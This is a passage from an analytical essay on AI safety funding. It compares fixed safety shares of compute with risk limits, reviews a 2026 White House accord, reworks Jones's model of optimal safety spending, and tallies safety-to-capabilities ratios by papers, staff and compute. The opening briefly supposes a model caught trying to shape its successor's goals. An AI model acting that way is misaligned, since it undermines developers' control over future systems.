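It also argues that a fixed share is worse than well-run limits on risk. A fixed share provides most of its extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak, but time is more useful later, when the systems are more dangerous and better at helping with safety research. A limit on risk, such as less than a 1% chance per month of extinction or a permanent loss of human control, could also push a company to withdraw a model that it caught trying to shape its successor's goals. Under a fixed share, the company could leave that model running and still comply. However, risk limits depend on the judgement of assessors, whom companies will lobby and a hostile government could misuse. A compute share applies equally to every company and is easier for auditors to check.

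The Institute for Progress favours a trigger rather than a permanent percentage. The government would identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move resources into safety, society's defences or new uses of existing AI. The institute leaves open whether the government should influence how companies divide the freed resources.

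### The White House accord

The most prominent recent agreement on AI safety sets no minimum, either as an amount or as a share, for the money, staff or compute that goes to safety. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and give a board committee oversight of the whole arrangement.

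A company could therefore comply whether its safety share was 1% or 30%, as long as its controls worked. This has some merit, since working controls are part of what a safety share is meant to fund. But a company can control today's models without researching the problems of much more capable ones, and under pressure to compete, it could cut that research without breaking the accord.

A safety share of spending could still be added later. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", though someone would first have to add a share to those steps. Duball reports that the signatories announced no means of enforcement, although Trump called the commitments morally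 binding. On the same day, Trump repeated his support for rapidly expanding data centres (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). If that expansion goes ahead, capabilities spending will probably keep rising, and the accord doesn't oblige companies to raise safety spending with it.

### Who can act on a share

A laboratory can change its safety share because it controls its spending on both safety and capabilities. Moving a hundred chips from training to safety research increases the resources for safety and reduces those for capabilities by the same amount. A laboratory that raises its own share may fall behind rivals that do not, but a regulator can remove this obstacle by raising the share at every company at once.

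A donor to a safety charity controls neither total safety spending nor total capabilities spending. If safety spending is $300 million and capabilities spending is $300 billion, the ratio is 0.1%. A gift of $1 million raises it to about 0.1003%. If companies then spend another $1 billion on capabilities, the ratio returns to exactly 0.1%, but the research that the donor paid for still exists. The donor needs to know whether that research did more good than the same money would have done elsewhere, and a target of 25% or a third does not help answer that.

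Some people fall between the two. A machine-learning researcher who moves from a capabilities team to a safety team takes one person from the first field and adds one to the second. A donor who funds a campaign to make safety shares compulsory by law is trying to change the ratio. That donor should want to know how likely the campaign is to succeed and how many other people are already working on it. The second figure is an absolute count of a much smaller field.

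Even a regulator should not look at the share alone. A company that devotes 50% of its 1,000 chips to safety uses 500, while one that devotes 5% of its 100,000 chips uses 5,000 and does ten times as much safety work. Published estimates of the share also vary widely with what people count, so a company can easily choose a flattering figure.

### Meeting a target by relabelling

Once safety's share becomes a target, the easiest way to reach it may be to relabel existing work. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on safety and 200 train its models to follow instructions more reliably. More reliable models are less likely to do something harmful, and they also sell better. By counting those 200 people as safety staff, the laboratory raises its safety share from 5% to 25% without changing anyone's work. The new figure would not be clearly false, because people in the field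 disagree about whether such work is safety research, as they do about training models on human feedback and studying what happens inside them.

A company can also label its spending accurately and meet the target, yet defeat the target's purpose. It might keep the safety projects that improve its products and drop those that no customer would pay for, such as research on systems that do not exist yet. An auditor checking the labels would not detect this. If companies underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to other people, the projects they drop are the ones that most need a rule to protect them.

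Publication makes both tactics less profitable, because competitors can copy any commercial advance that comes out of the safety budget. The AI Futures Project also considers keeping the research private and having auditors confirm that it is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using the findings in its own best models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum according to that gain. The auditors would catch a company that filled its quota with product improvements, but not one that filled it with large, uninformative experiments that help neither safety nor sales. Publication would at least let other researchers see that those experiments were worthless. But someone would have to judge the quality of the research to exclude them from the quota, and regulators choose simple percentages largely to avoid such judgements.

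## The case for measuring safety against what is needed

A third measure compares safety spending with the amount that would be worth spending. The other two, total safety spending and its ratio to capabilities spending, don't show how much would be enough. Coefficient Giving uses the third measure loosely when it describes AI safety as underfunded relative to the scale of the risks. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much would be worth spending in the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

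### What it is worth to remove a 1% risk

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule justifies its cost. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk, although he doesn't think anyone chose that 4% as the right amount. He places no value on future generations in his main calculation.

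How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of some years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or does not. The person should keep adding to safety until the last dollar of consumption given up is worth as much as the extra chance of survival it buys. The risk follows the curve

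risk = r × (1 − f) + r × f × e^(−ax)

Here r is the baseline risk with no safety spending, f is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, x is the share of GDP spent on safety each year, and a sets how quickly risk falls as spending rises. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and no budget can bring the risk below r × (1 − f).

At the baseline values, the risk is 1%, spending can remove half of it, and the danger arrives in ten years. Effectiveness is one half, which means that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. This would lower the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones notes in slides from August 2025.

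Any spending at all is worthwhile only if

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay > 1

Willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left when the danger arrives. After discounting, those years are worth about 120 times annual consumption, which the model treats as equal to GDP. Removing half of a 1% risk is therefore worth 0.5% of 120, or 0.6 years of GDP. The product is then 1/2 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above the threshold of 1, so the first dollar of safety spending yields about $3 of benefit. If the baseline risk, the removable fraction or the effectiveness were a fifth as large, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

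### Ten million simulations

With all inputs at their baseline values, the best budget in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year. The table gives the range Jones allowed for each input in his simulations, and the best budget when only that input changes.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations | Best budget, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 1% | 0% to 2% | 8.3 at 0.5%; 23.2 at 2% |
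| Fraction that spending can remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 5.9 at 0.2; 20.8 at 0.8 |
| Effectiveness of a year's GDP | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 | 7.2 at 0.2; 12.5 at 0.8 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | 8.3 at $5 million; 20.2 at $15 million |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 5 to 20 | 16.9 at 5; 10.2 at 20 |

The best budget is lower when safety work is very ineffective, because the money buys little, and when it is very effective, because a smaller sum achieves most of what is needed.

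Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing each input at random from its range with every value equally likely. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs, zero in 33.1%, and in between in the remaining 1.8%. When he gave some weight to a future population as large as today's, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of runs where the best budget was zero fell to 15%. Allowing baseline risks of up to 10% gave an average of 20.7%.

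The ranges are guesses, so 65.1% is not the probability that a large budget is justified. Each run finds the best budget for someone who knows all the inputs, but a government has to choose one budget without knowing them, so the average is not a recommended budget.

### Ten years of work at one year's cost

The budgets are also larger than Jones's own assumptions justify. At the baseline, removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years removes two-thirds of that risk, which is worth about 40% of one year's GDP, but costs 158%, roughly four times as much.

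The discrepancy comes from the treatment of time. The model includes ten years of safety work when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost. If we include the cost of all ten years, the number of years cancels and the condition becomes

effectiveness × willingness to pay > 1

At the baseline, this product is 0.3 instead of 3, and the best budget is zero. A simpler check gives the same answer. Spending a year's GDP, about $86,000 per person, would lower each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. That is $34 million for each American life saved, more than the $10 million at which the government values a life.

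A large budget is still justified if the risk is higher. The products above are approximations. With the exact curve and the other inputs at the baseline, some spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year, even with all ten years of costs included. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

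The result also depends on what the first few billion dollars would achieve. In a rougher estimate, Jones assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. He multiplies that ratio, 0.01, by a risk of 1% and by 180 (the value of a life in years of consumption) to get about 1.8% of GDP. Including ten years of costs reduces this to about 0.18%, or $56 billion a year, which is still nearly 200 times the $300 million that the world spent on AI safety in 2022. But the inputs are very uncertain. In slides from July 2025, Jones assumed that the risk was ten times smaller and the spending ten times as effective, which left the answer at 1.8%.

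These two estimates differ because they make opposite assumptions about small budgets. On the exponential curve, each dollar removes almost the same amount of risk until spending reaches trillions of dollars. Doubling today's safety budget would hardly change the value of the next dollar, so it barely matters how neglected the field is. In the rougher estimate, a 1% increase in spending has the same proportional effect at any budget size. Adding 1% to a small budget takes few dollars, so the next dollar is worth far more when the field is small, much as it is under logarithmic returns.

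### Where capabilities spending could enter

The model has no variable for capabilities spending. Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on reducing the resulting risk. The obvious way to add capabilities spending is through the baseline risk, since more capable systems may be more dangerous. In the original results, doubling that risk from 1% to 2% raises the best safety budget from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP. If a tenfold rise in capabilities spending doubled the risk, the best safety budget would grow by about half, whereas keeping the ratio of safety to capabilities spending constant would require ten times as much safety spending.

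Besides affecting baseline risk, capabilities spending could bring the danger forward, which shortens the time available and raises the best yearly safety budget. It could make people richer, so that they lose less by giving up a dollar of consumption, and it could make survival more valuable if AI leads to higher living standards and longer lives. It could also change how effective safety spending is. Coefficient Giving says it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI capabilities were raising the returns to technical safety work, and is now catching up.

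The two kinds of spending are also linked because slowing AI development is a way to reduce the risk. The economist Joshua Gans argues that it is the only currently known way to deal with superintelligent AI, and that people won't use it because AI is too valuable. Jones lists slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, among the possible strategies. A country that slowed development to reduce the risk would give up or delay benefits of AI, but might not increase its safety research budget at all. The best amount to spend on reducing risk, counting the lost or delayed benefits, is therefore not necessarily the best budget for safety research. Jones also asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research, which would increase safety funding and make AI development more expensive.

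### Most causes fall short of their ideal budget

A campaigner could make the same complaint about almost any cause. Children still die of malaria because they lack a cheap bed net, and few diseases receive as much research money as valuing each life at $10 million would justify. Donors cannot fully fund all these causes, so they have to choose between them.

Asteroid defence shows how far actual spending can fall below this standard, even for a threat that could kill everyone. In *Existential AI risk*, a published reply to Jones, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) estimated that the United States had lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by about 12 in a million, at a cost of roughly $3 billion. With 340 million people, that is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. If we use the lower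 value in his original condition, the product falls from 3 to 0.3 and the best budget is zero.

Chevalier does not conclude that the low figure is correct. People may find it hard to judge small probabilities, and each country has a reason to let others pay, since a deflected asteroid or a safer AI system protects everyone. But she also says people may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case the $10 million figure would be the wrong one to use.

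A government is better placed than a donor to act on an estimate of need, because it can raise taxes and already uses the $10 million figure to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim is easier to defend than any particular percentage of GDP, because $1 billion a year would be only about 0.003% of GDP. The claim still depends on the first few billion dollars being reasonably well spent.

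### What a shortfall tells a donor

The 2025 EA Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) uses the model's results to argue that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on AI safety as the whole world spent in 2024, which it puts at just over $100 million (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025). Even in the original version of the model, the first dollar brings a benefit of about $3, so the multiple does not make the next dollar thousands of times more valuable than a dollar spent elsewhere. A donor needs the returns function, which shows how the value of extra money changes as funding grows, rather than the funding gap, which is a sum still to be raised. Dalton (2017) draws this distinction in *Defining returns functions and funding gaps*.

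A commenter on the post objected that GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million in the model. Impatient_Longtermist agreed that this mattered for choosing between causes, but replied that Jones was addressing policymakers in the terms governments use. The objection as stated also compares two different quantities, what a government would pay to save a life ($10 million) and what it costs a charity to save one ($5,000).

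To compare AI safety with GiveWell's charities, we need its cost per life saved. At the model's baseline, spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points. Counting all 8 billion people alive, that saves 20 million lives on average, at about $1.5 million each, or 300 times GiveWell's figure. The rougher estimate is that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level. If that holds for a world budget of $300 million a year, spending 1% more for ten years costs $30 million and lowers a 1% risk by 0.0001 percentage points. That saves 8,000 lives on average, at $3,750 each, slightly cheaper than GiveWell's charities.

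The two answers differ by a factor of about 400, although both use the same 1% risk and take their effectiveness assumptions from the same paper. Valuing future generations would favour AI safety under either assumption, but it would not show which assumption was right.

### Estimating marginal value directly

Neglectedness was supposed to help people who did not know how much good an extra dollar would do. But calculating the needed budget requires an estimate of how much risk each further dollar removes, and anyone who has that estimate can work out the value of the next dollar without knowing how far current spending falls short.

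Some people therefore want to drop neglectedness and estimate marginal value directly. A short post on the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page calls the concept, with deliberate exaggeration, "a disaster" for effective altruism. Its writer thinks the standard formula replaces one hard question with two: how solvable the whole problem is, and how many resources already go to it. The second is harder than it looks when much of the existing money is badly spent. The post gives examples of good opportunities in crowded fields. The world spends more than $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy found and supported work on protein design that later won a Nobel Prize. In American politics, effective altruists have started or funded polling and message-testing groups that outperformed established ones.

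Direct estimates are harder to make for AI safety. To match GiveWell's $5,000 per life, a $10 million grant would have to save 2,000 lives on average, which means lowering the chance of extinction by one in four million. Nobody can observe such a small change in that risk, whereas a campaign can test whether a message changes voters' minds. A donor can more easily find out whether a research team is likely to produce a test that AI companies will use, and whether another team would have produced it anyway. To answer the second question, the donor still has to count the people already working on such tests.

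## How large the ratio is under different ways of counting

The ratio of safety resources to capabilities resources at about the same date can be 1 to 11 or 1 to 5,300, depending on which resources are counted. The table lists the main ratios for 2025 and 2026, starting with the one in which safety's share is largest. The grants in the table come from the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder.

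| Comparison | Safety side | Other side | Ratio | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, 2026 | 999 safety papers | 10,980 other papers | 1 to 11 | A language model sorted papers by title and abstract |
| Research compute at Anthropic, 13–20 July 2026 | 6% | 94% | 1 to 16 | The company's own estimate |
| Papers with ties to safety organisations or funders, 2026 | 150 papers | about 11,800 other papers | 1 to 80 | Search of affiliations and acknowledgements |
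| Grants and research compute, 2025 | $140 million in grants | about $12 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1 to 85 | Estimated compute bills multiplied by the share for research |
| Technical staff, September 2025 | 620 people | 100,000 capabilities researchers | 1 to 160 | Count of safety organisations; the 100,000 is an assumption |
| Grants and capital spending, 2025 | $140 million in grants | $410 billion at four technology companies | 1 to 2,900 | Reported totals |
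| Grants in 2025 and capital spending in 2026 | $140 million in grants | up to $740 billion at the same four companies | 1 to 5,300 | Company plans; the years do not match |

The ratios for papers and for Anthropic's compute divide one total into safety and everything else. The other ratios compare two separate figures, and the result depends far more on which larger figure is chosen than on any uncertainty about the safety figure.

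### Compute inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a frontier laboratory comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company proposed that laboratories report how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. It also reported that safety work used about 6% of its own research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems used about 12%.

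The 6% figure covers a single week, which may not be typical. If a large training run doubled Anthropic's research compute while its safety projects used the same amount as before, the safety share would fall to 3%. Anthropic also reported the figure itself, though it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such numbers from inside the company.

Compute is also a poor measure of effort. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reported Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute does not measure the company's whole safety effort. Suppose a laboratory has 100 safety researchers who use 1,000 chips and 100 capabilities researchers who use 99,000. Its ratio of safety to capabilities is 1 to 1 by staff and 1 to 99 by compute.

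The 6% also leaves out the chips that serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic put about 60% of its 2025 compute spending into research and development. If that was still true in July 2026, safety used about 3.6% of all the company's compute, a ratio of 1 to 27.

### Why capital spending overstates capabilities research

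The largest ratios in the table use capital spending, which covers data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Fortune*'s *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The total is up to $740 billion. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Tom's Hardware*'s *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

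Much of this equipment never trains a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's models for business customers. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its compute for the systems that choose posts and advertisements for people's feeds. Epoch AI calls its figures for individual laboratories tentative, but even if they were far off, a great deal of compute would still be outside these laboratories.

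The laboratories also use many of their chips to answer customers' questions and write code for them. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The accounts that Anthropic published in preparation for going public show that serving paying customers took at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, as well as research.

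These shares allow a rough correction. Counting only the half of the $410 billion that is for the five laboratories, and only the half of that for research, leaves about $100 billion. The ratio of the $140 million in grants to this spending is about 1:700, rather than 1:2,900. Even $100 billion is probably too high, because data centres last for years and companies that are building quickly pay for far more equipment in a year than they wear out.

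One can also estimate the ratio from what the laboratories pay for compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If half of that went to research, it spent $8 billion on research compute. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, or about $6.5 billion. If 60% of that went to research, it spent about $4 billion. The total of $12 billion is the narrow figure in the table, and it gives a ratio of 1 to 85.

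The $12 billion figure is too low as a measure of capabilities research in general, because it leaves out salaries, Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese company. Adding the cloud companies' capital spending to correct this would count many chips twice, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies.

### Safety money that grant totals miss

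Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $140 million in grants in 2025. The funder supplied over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety at the start of that year. If it also supplied over half of the money for technical research, all donors together gave less than $280 million, and counting all of them would at most double the ratio.

The companies' own safety spending matters far more. If OpenAI and Anthropic had each used 6% of their research compute for safety in 2025, the share that Anthropic reported for a week in July 2026, that would have been $720 million of the $12 billion, five times the funder's grants. With the grants included, safety spending would total $860 million against the remaining $11.3 billion, a ratio of 1 to 13. OpenAI's true share may well be lower, but even 2% at both companies would come to $240 million, more than the grants. Comparing nonprofit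 grants with company spending therefore counts everything these companies spend on capabilities but omits what may be the largest part of safety spending.

Grant totals also omit government spending, including staff salaries. The 2025 staff count lists about 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These 135 people made up about 12% of the field's known staff.

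The two EA Forum estimates of total safety spending, roughly $300 million for 2022 and just over $100 million for 2024, should not be read as a trend because they almost certainly cover different kinds of spending. Together they would imply that the field lost two thirds of its money in two years, yet its staff more than doubled over about the same period. Dividing each estimate by that year's capital spending would show a sharp fall in the ratio, much of which would come from the change in method.

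The philanthropic figure could soon be much larger. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, or about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not promised the money to AI safety. If a tenth of it went to safety over ten years, it would add about $380 million a year, nearly three times Coefficient Giving's technical grants in 2025. Someone would still have to find good projects to fund, and in November 2025 Coefficient Giving had only three people on its technical team to evaluate grants.

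### A headcount with half of the ratio missing

The best count of people, from September 2025, lists 68 active technical safety organisations with about 620 full-time staff, and 45 policy, governance and advocacy organisations with 489. Its compiler used an AI research tool to find the organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

Capabilities researchers have not been counted as carefully, so the table uses 100,000, the round number from the earlier race example. That gives 1 technical safety researcher for every 160 capabilities researchers, or about 1 for every 90 if policy staff are included with the safety researchers. Counting only the 10,000 capabilities researchers closest to frontier models gives 1 technical safety researcher for every 16. The safety count can't show which ratio is right.

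Critics of the count thought that it missed many people. It covers organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute heavily to it, so it leaves out academics who work on the subject without using the label, as well as many researchers in China. It also overcounts. It lists 25 staff at a Cambridge research centre, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks of very advanced AI. It also includes Apart Research twice.

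Its figures for the main laboratories are 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Tripling all three would raise the field's technical staff from 620 to 790 and the ratio from 1 to 160 to about 1 to 127. A different guess about the number of capabilities researchers could change the ratio by a factor of ten.

### Safety's share of research papers

Safety looks much less neglected when counted by papers. One analysis covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified each paper, based on its title and abstract, as AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Safety accounted for 0.3% of papers in 2019, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

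A share of 8.3% means one safety paper for every 11 others. Those others include work on fairness and reliability, so there would be somewhat fewer than 11 capabilities papers for each safety paper.

The result depends on a generous definition of safety. The largest topics are interpretability, with 657 papers over the whole period, and alignment training, with 457. Another 298 papers deal with adversarial robustness, or how well a model handles inputs designed to fool it. Excluding alignment training and adversarial robustness, which companies also have commercial reasons to pursue, lowers safety's share for the whole period from 4.2% to 2.8%. The analysis found far fewer papers on topics closer to the fear of losing control over AI, with 34 on scheming and deception and nine on AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing harm even if it has bad goals.

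Few of the authors seem to belong to the field that donors fund. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a confirmed tie to a safety organisation or funder on the analysts' list. Counting only those gives one safety paper for every 80 others. The search probably missed some ties (the analysts estimate about a tenth of affiliations), but that would barely change the ratio. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such ties. Most of the growth since then has therefore come from researchers whom a count of safety organisations would miss.

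The number of papers is also an imprecise measure of effort. A paper may take one student a few months or a large team a year, and counts of conference papers leave out the reports and blog posts in which safety researchers publish much of their work. Still, the analysts applied one method to the same conferences every year, so the trend is more reliable than the figure for any single year.

### What laboratories choose to publish

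*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke 2026) compared AI companies' reputations for safety with what they publish, using 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, and Finke fitted a separate trend for each company. Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, which has a reputation as the company most concerned with safety. The 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did, so the data do not support a firm ranking.

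The decline at Anthropic may not be real. Commenters told Finke that the company posts many of its safety results on a separate website that the analysis did not cover. They also pointed out that laboratories rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models, while DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its main models.

Secrecy about capabilities research can make safety's share of a laboratory's publications much larger than its share of the actual research. A laboratory with 60 safety projects and 940 capabilities projects might publish all its safety work and a tenth of the rest. Readers would see 60 safety papers and 94 others, so safety would appear to be 39% of its research when the true figure is 6%. If the laboratory then announced more products, safety's share of its publications would fall even though it did as much safety research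 as before. The table therefore has no ratio for laboratory publications.

### Where 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 10,000 come from

People often say that the world spends 1,000 or 10,000 times as much on making AI powerful as on making it safe. Both ratios come from dividing a rough estimate of what the technology industry invests by a rough estimate of safety funding, and neither seems to rest on a single study.

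Comparing the estimate of $300 million in safety spending in 2022 with $300 billion of industry spending gives a ratio of 1 to 1,000. Figures for 2025 give a similar ratio of about 1 to 1,500, based on less than $280 million from all donors for technical research and $410 billion of capital spending. The claim of 1 to 1,000 is therefore about right as a comparison of grants with investment in data centres, but it does not compare safety research with capabilities research.

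Comparing the estimate of just over $100 million for safety in 2024 with the whole industry's AI capital spending, which Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, gives a ratio of about 1 to 10,000. The two popular ratios differ tenfold because this one uses a safety figure a third as large and an industry figure more than three times as large. The industry figure is larger partly because it is for 2026, two years later than the safety figure.

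Neither comparison includes the laboratories' own safety research, and both include chips used to recommend Instagram videos as part of capabilities research. Replacing the trillion dollars with the $12 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spent on research compute, while keeping the $100 million for safety, changes the ratio from 1:10,000 to 1:120.

### Whether capabilities grew faster

The argument that safety is becoming more neglected assumes that capabilities resources have grown faster than safety resources. Testing this requires data on both over the same years. The assumption holds when we compare safety staff with computing power, but it fails for conference papers. For recent grants, the result depends on what they are compared with.

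| Years | Growth in safety | Growth on the other side | Which grew faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Safety papers: 83 times | Other papers at the same conferences: 4.3 times | Safety |
| 2022–2025 | Safety staff: 2.75 times | World AI computing capacity: about 36 times | Capabilities |
| 2024–2025 | Coefficient Giving's technical grants: 3.5 times | Capital spending by the largest cloud companies: 1.7 times | Safety |
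| 2024–2025 | Coefficient Giving's technical grants: 3.5 times | OpenAI's total compute: about 4 times | Capabilities, narrowly |

The paper counts are the best-matched comparison because the analysts used the same method to count safety papers and other papers. The number of safety papers grew by such a large factor partly because it started at only nine in 2019. But safety papers still grew faster than other papers from 2024 to 2025, doubling from 370 to 744 while other papers increased by about a third.

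The staff figures show the opposite pattern. The field had about 400 people in 2022, of whom 300 did technical work, and about 1,100 in 2025. Technical safety staff have grown by about 21% a year since 2010, doubling roughly every three and a half years. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, which is a factor of 36 over three years.

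This pair, however, compares staff numbers with computing power, which grows faster than the spending on it because chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The growth of new supply has also slowed since 2023. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year. That is still more than three times the growth rate of technical safety staff, so the conclusion holds when dollars are counted instead of chips, but by a much smaller margin.

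Comparing the number of safety staff with the number of machine-learning researchers might give a different result again. Non-safety papers, a crude measure of how many people do machine-learning research, increased by 2.3 times between 2022 and 2025. Safety staff grew slightly faster than that if policy work is included, and slightly more slowly if it isn't.

The grant figures cover only one year and one funder. Coefficient Giving's technical grants rose from $40 million to $140 million mainly because it had tripled the team that evaluates them, and it could not repeat that increase every year without a lot of hiring. The comparison with OpenAI is also closer than it appears in the table. The company's compute grew about fourfold, but the share of its compute spending that went to research fell from about three quarters to about half. If the share of its chips used for research fell in the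 same proportion, its research compute grew only about 2.8 times, less than the grants did.

The four technology companies plan to increase capital spending by up to 80% in 2026, and OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. To keep the 2025 ratio of grants to capital spending, Coefficient Giving would have to make about $250 million in technical grants in 2026. Changes in safety's share inside the laboratories are harder to measure, because Anthropic has reported data for only one week.

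## Whether capabilities work also produces safety

Some capabilities spending may also make AI safer, even though that isn't its purpose. 80,000 Hours calls this kind of work indirect effort. The ratio of safety to capabilities spending counts it only as capabilities spending. If there is a lot of it, part of the capabilities budget should be counted as safety spending instead, and safety is less neglected than it looks.

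### Safety research under other names

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 EA Forum post by a PhD student writing as technicalities, argues that university research on capabilities can also improve safety. Estimates at the time put the AI safety field at fewer than 100 people, or less than $50 million a year. According to the post, these estimates left out academics working on related problems such as robustness, which means keeping a system working when its inputs are noisy. A system that noise can break is less useful and less safe, so robustness research is both capabilities work and safety work.

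The post starts from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimates what fraction of their work is relevant:

relevant fraction = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that goes to capabilities, and S is the share that goes to short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety. SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps control far more advanced AI.

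Suppose, for illustration, that C is 90%, S is 5%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. The relevant fraction is then 0.95%, or about 855 of 90,000 academics. The post assumes that a unit of this work contributes 80% less to safety than a unit of deliberate safety work, which leaves the equivalent of 171 safety researchers. A review of the field's output in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. With these inputs, academics contributed more than the whole field of deliberate safety research. The post concludes that the two contributions were at least of the same order of magnitude, though its author had little confidence in the numbers.

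Buck, the first commenter, gave the post about a 30% chance of being roughly right on this. He thought alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people working on something else will seldom help with its core problems. He estimated that deliberate safety work accounted for about 70% of the total value. Everyone else would then have contributed three sevenths as much as the safety field, so the 855 academics in the illustration would be worth 47 safety researchers, and the discount would be about 94% instead of 80%. He also pointed out that the post lists nine academic contributions over two decades but rates two pieces of the field's work from a single year as more significant.

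Another commenter observed that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because many academics study animals. Benjamin Todd had noted that almost any cause receives indirect effort, so this effort lowers AI safety's ranking only if AI safety receives more of it than other causes do. Much of the disagreement is about the value of SL. Ordinary research helps if the dangers of very advanced AI are harder versions of problems that engineers already face. But if they are a different kind of problem, SL is close to zero, and academics contribute almost nothing to safety no matter how many of them there are.

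technicalities did not think that the argument changed AI safety's priority, because the field was still tiny beside investment in capabilities and small for its importance.

### Counting indirect effort once

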